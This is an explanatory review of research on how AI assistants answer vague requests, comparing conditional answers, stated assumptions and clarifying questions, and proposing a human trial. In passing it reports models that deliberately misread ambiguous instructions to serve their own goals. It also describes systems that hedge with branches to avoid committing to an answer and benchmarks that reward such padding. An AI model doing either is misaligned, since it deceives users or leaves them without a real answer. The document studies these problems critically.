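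Stating an assumption could take less of users' time than giving a conditional answer. Suppose the assumption takes 2 seconds to read, 80% of the people who meant B notice it, and asking again takes them 20 seconds. In the 90% case, the stated assumption misleads 20 people and takes 45 seconds of users' time per error avoided, compared with 200 for the conditional answer. But if only half of the people who meant B notice the assumption, it misleads 50, as many as the conditional answer does.

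A clarifying question could take even less of users' time per error avoided. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of agents that search for an object the user has described vaguely, 20 people took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a question with two possible answers and 9.3 seconds to answer an open-ended one. If all 1,000 users answered correctly in 2.7 seconds, they would spend 9 seconds per error avoided in the 70% case. This estimate leaves out the wait for the next reply and the people who leave without answering.

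### Conditional answers in simulated film recommendations

In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues published an early comparison of these replies in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model label them. More than 23% lacked information so important that a good answer would be difficult, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as over 25%. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street. Another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore, which could have too many explanations for a conditional answer to cover.

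GPT-4 gave conditional answers, which Herlihy and colleagues call "hedges", and asked clarifying questions more often as queries became vaguer, but direct answers remained by far the most common response, even to very vague queries.

Herlihy and colleagues compared how useful the replies were by simulating users who wanted a film and had up to four requirements. The opening request included only some of them. If the chatbot recommended films, the conversation ended. If it asked a question, another language model played the user and revealed a requirement only when the chatbot asked about it. The score was the share of the requirements that a film met, averaged over every film in the reply.

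Conditional answers scored lower than direct ones. Clarifying questions scored zero on the first turn because they included no film recommendations, but they did better by the second turn, especially for the vaguest requests.

The averaging counts against conditional answers. Suppose a reply lists six films under different conditions. Two films meet all four of the user's requirements and the other four meet only one, so the reply scores 0.5. A direct reply with six films that each meet two requirements also scores 0.5, though none of them is what the user wants. A reader who followed the conditions would look only at the two suitable films, so for that reader the conditional answer should score 1.

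The study measured the user's effort by the number of words in the first reply. Clarifying questions were the shortest replies, but this count leaves out the user's typing and the recommendation that follows. Direct replies to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and long lists. Word count also doesn't reflect that a clearly labelled list can be easier to read than a dense paragraph of the same length.

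Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly to blame for these habits. Annotators usually compare two possible replies to a question that someone else wrote. They can't be sure what that person meant, so a long reply that covers every case may look like the safe choice. Unlike the user, they don't have to find their own answer in it. They are also less likely to see the better answer that a clarifying question leads to, and they may give the ratings they think are expected of them.

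This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It also only partly fits GPT-4's behavior, since a preference for covering every case should have produced more conditional answers than GPT-4 gave. The long direct replies suggest that training may have rewarded extra material with or without conditions.

### Less checking after a clarifying question

An AI assistant can ask a clarifying question, learn what the user meant, and still give a wrong answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, while the others got a reply immediately.

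Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. One of the three replies met every requirement, while the other two each broke one. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but a faulty reply could respect the user's wish to install it themselves and still recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
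|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies where the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check the reply, although their general trust in the assistant was about the same. They accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. So most of the extra acceptance of faulty replies involved faults in the parts that the questions covered.

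The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so these results don't show that people became much worse at telling good replies from bad ones. With questions, people accepted more replies of both kinds, partly because the replies fitted their preferences better. They asked for changes on grounds of taste after 11% of replies, down from 19%. The difference in how often they named the fault could be due to chance.

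The harm from asking first depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the replies in this study were faulty. If the same acceptance rates held for an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, asking first would lead users to accept about 135 more correct replies and 13 more faulty ones per 1,000. That could be acceptable when users are choosing earbuds but not when they are choosing a medicine.

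The shorter review could also be a benefit. People who had answered questions spent about 21 seconds less on the evaluation page as well, so they saved 46 seconds in total, not counting the time they spent answering the questions.

Zheng and colleagues did not test conditional answers, and it is hard to predict whether those would have the same effect. They offer two explanations for their results, but the experiment can't separate the two. One is that the exchange itself makes people feel that the assistant has dealt with the matter. A conditional answer involves no exchange, so it might leave readers more watchful. The other is that people relax when a reply matches their preference. A branch that begins "If you want to install it yourself" would also match their preference, so the reader might overlook the two-week delivery just as easily.

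### Vague requests in real conversations

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to see how often vague requests visibly cause trouble. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that hides individual conversations, and the Stanford team interpreted the results.

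| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request alone | 18.8% | 9% |
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% | 21% |
| The model alone, for example through a made-up fact | 38.6% | 19% |
| A user with hostile aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Vague requests therefore played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. The study doesn't report what share of vague requests led to trouble. That share would be about 60% if half of all conversations contained a vague request, and 30% if all of them did. Vague requests do seem to be normal, since the most common rating for the specificity of users' language is 2 on a scale from 1 to either 5 or 6 (the paper gives both).

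The figures are also fairly uncertain because a language model assigned the labels. Shao and colleagues compared its labels with their own on ten conversations for each attribute and found 56% agreement. They then revised the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because the same conversations guided the revisions, this match is weak evidence that the labels are right on the quarter of a million others.

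The definition of friction makes it hard to compare types of reply. It includes clarification loops, so a useful clarifying question might count as friction. A single answer to the wrong reading might not count if the user never notices, so logs like these can miss the errors that conditional answers are meant to prevent.

Anthropic describes much friction as productive, because seeing an attempt pushes people to work out what they want. When users asked questions to clear up a misunderstanding, the labelling model classified the outcome as productive 67% of the time. This is a point in favor of giving a quick first answer when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as with the wording of an email.

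### Do branches reveal a guess or avoid making one?

The case for conditional answers is that a single answer to an underspecified question relies on a guess, which the user can't correct without seeing it. Su and Cardie similarly argue that a helpful assistant should ask clarifying questions instead of silently assuming what the user meant. Saparina and Lapata want each answer to come with its interpretation. They also cite research in which models deliberately misread ambiguous instructions to serve their own goals over the user's. Stating the interpretation would make such misreadings easier to catch.

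On this view, the reader's extra work is small because choosing a branch takes a moment, and it is hard to avoid because the system could only guess which branch applies.

The argument against conditional answers is that a system can use them to avoid committing itself. A reply that covers every possibility is hard to call wrong, even if it doesn't help. For example, someone might describe a mole, ask whether it looks dangerous, and get the reply "If it is harmless, you don't need treatment. If it isn't, see a doctor." Both statements are true, but they don't tell the person whether the mole looks dangerous, which was the question.

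A system can also leave the user work it should have done itself. If someone has spent ten minutes asking about the Louisville women's team, a reply that starts with the men's titles makes them repeat a choice they already made. If the missing fact is the current exchange rate, the system should look it up instead of giving an answer for each possible rate.

Each argument is right about some replies. A branch is useful when its condition depends on something the user knows and the system can't find out, or when it tells the user about a complication such as the vacated title. It is an evasion when the system could have checked the condition itself, or when the condition is what the user was asking about. The branch also has to be definite enough that it could be wrong, like "two official titles, or three counting 2013" rather than "the number depends on how you count."

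Developers can partly test this by taking a set of underspecified questions and adding the missing detail earlier in the conversation for half of them. If a system uses conditional answers to handle real ambiguity, it should stop giving them in that half. If it gives them as often as in the other half, it is creating unnecessary work for users.

### Benchmarks that reward covering everything

Benchmarks can encourage evasion if they reward a reply for every interpretation it covers and ignore the effort needed to read it. Suppose a question has three valid interpretations, intended by 80%, 15% and 5% of users, and every branch that addresses a valid interpretation gives the right answer. Recall is the share of valid interpretations covered, precision is the share of branches that address a valid interpretation, and F1 combines the two.

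| Branches in the reply | Recall | F1 | Users whose reading is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common reading | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| The two most common | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three and three spurious branches | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Recall is the same for the last two replies, although the final one is twice as long and half of it is useless. F1 penalises the spurious branches, but it still rises by 20 points when a reply adds a third branch that only 5% of users need. Neither measure shows whether users found the right branch.

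Coverage measures are common in this field. *CORG* (2025), which tests answers drawn from several related documents, uses four measures on ambiguous questions. Three check how many of the expected names and answers appear in the reply. For the fourth, a small question-answering model reads the reply and tries to answer each fully specified version of the question. An extra branch should lower that score only if it confuses the small model. Saparina and Lapata's reward for ambiguous questions also does not penalize spurious branches, which their model produced in large numbers.

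A system may even get credit for the same answer twice by rewording it. *A²Search* (2025) warns that a model could raise its recall this way, and counts only distinct reference answers to prevent this. However, *QO-Bench* (2026) checked the replies to 735 questions that called for lists and found that most systems listed too few items rather than too many.

Medical benchmarks have a similar problem with length. HealthBench scores a reply by how many items on a list of criteria it meets, and longer replies can meet more of them. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses this correction:

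$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000).$$

Here $s$ is the original score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length of the reply in characters and $c$ is a fixed penalty per character, which is 0.0000784 on the hard version of the test. The KMed model's replies averaged about 4,100 characters there, which lowers its score by about 16 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700, which raises its score by about 2. The correction changed KMed's ranking against both commercial models in the comparison. A 200-character branch would subtract 1.6 points, so it would raise the score only if it met criteria worth more than that.

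It is hard to know how large such a penalty should be. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed replies, and used the results to adjust the scores of ten models. But asking for more detail changes a reply's content as well as its length, so the adjustment is only a rough check.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason not to penalise length by itself. For any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for all six judge models. But two groups of answers had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868), even though one group was more than twice as long as the other. The judges seem to have rewarded answers for meeting the criteria, not for their length. However, if the criteria include every reading of a question, even a judge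 that ignores length will reward a conditional answer for covering readings that hardly anyone means.

A better score would weight each interpretation of the question by how many users intend it, and subtract points for wrong answers and reading time. It would still need an estimate of how often readers follow the wrong branch, which can only come from testing with people.

### A fair trial

A trial should use real people who want answers to their own questions. Language models that play the user are much cheaper, but they make the assistant's task too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the place of the simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start, and the agents succeeded more often with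 them than with people. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulators are especially unsuitable for testing conditional answers. Berant and colleagues found that always giving a conditional answer raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, but their simulated user had access to the intended reading of the question when it chose a branch. Real people also answer clarifying questions more briefly than simulators do. In *ProCompNav*, 89% of participants' answers to open-ended questions had three words or fewer.

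Assigning tasks to people is better than simulating users, but the participants are still told what to want. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study played customers with written instructions, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had a list of requirements on the screen. The crowd workers who preferred clarifying questions on 59 of 100 ambiguous questions judged only descriptions of the replies and did not need the answers.

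Studies can test follow-up questions on people's own requests, as Tix and Binsted did in two projects. In their pilot, *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, eight people asked an AI to write something for them, such as a letter, and then answered three follow-up questions. Each person rated one version that used their answers and one that didn't, and about half preferred the one that didn't. The larger follow-up, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), had a more positive result, as its title indicates. But everyone in both studies answered the questions before seeing either version, so the studies can't show how people react to a reply that comes without any questions first.

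A fair trial could work like this:

1. Recruit people who have a question of their own. Before they see a reply, ask what they need the answer for. "I'm writing a quiz about official records" reveals which Louisville count they want without drawing attention to the ambiguity.
2. Have the system prepare the readings and an answer to each. Build all four types of reply from this material, so that the facts are the same and only the format differs.
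3. Assign each person at random to get a single answer, a stated assumption, a conditional answer or a clarifying question. Keep them in that group for several weeks, since people may learn to skip branches or ignore questions.
4. After each reply, ask people to write down the answer they will use and how sure they are of it. Someone who doesn't know which group they were in then compares it with the right answer for their purpose.
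5. Record the total time, including typing, waiting and follow-up questions. Count people who leave before getting an answer as part of their group.

Some users will have no opinion on details such as the vacated title. Either number could count as right for them if they can say what it includes.

The trial should also include clear questions that the system wrongly flags as underspecified. Otherwise, it would measure the benefits of conditional answers but not the drawbacks of unnecessary ones. It should report results separately for phones, computers and speech, and for questions with and without a dominant reading.

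The layout of a clarifying question can affect the result. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 12 people used a health assistant that gave an answer together with clarifying questions. Six preferred the questions in a separate column, and four preferred everything in one column. Some didn't realize at first that they could expand a collapsed answer. A short pilot would catch problems like this before they affected a whole group.

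The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how often the single answer misleads. If each person asks one question, the trial needs just over 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in confident errors from 30% to 5%. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 per group, or roughly 1,700 in all. Detecting a drop from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 per group, but such a small benefit would rarely justify 10 extra seconds of reading for everyone.

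A separate experiment could plant harmless errors in the replies, as Zheng and colleagues did, to see whether people check a conditional answer more carefully than an answer that follows a clarifying question. Participants should work on assigned tasks, because giving people false answers to their own questions about medicine or money would be unethical.

Comparing conditional answers with stated assumptions would probably be most informative, because both reveal the system's guess but a stated assumption takes less time to read. If people who meant another reading nearly always notice the assumption and ask again, the extra branches are mostly unnecessary work. If many of them miss it and leave with the wrong answer, the branches prevent errors that a stated assumption does not.
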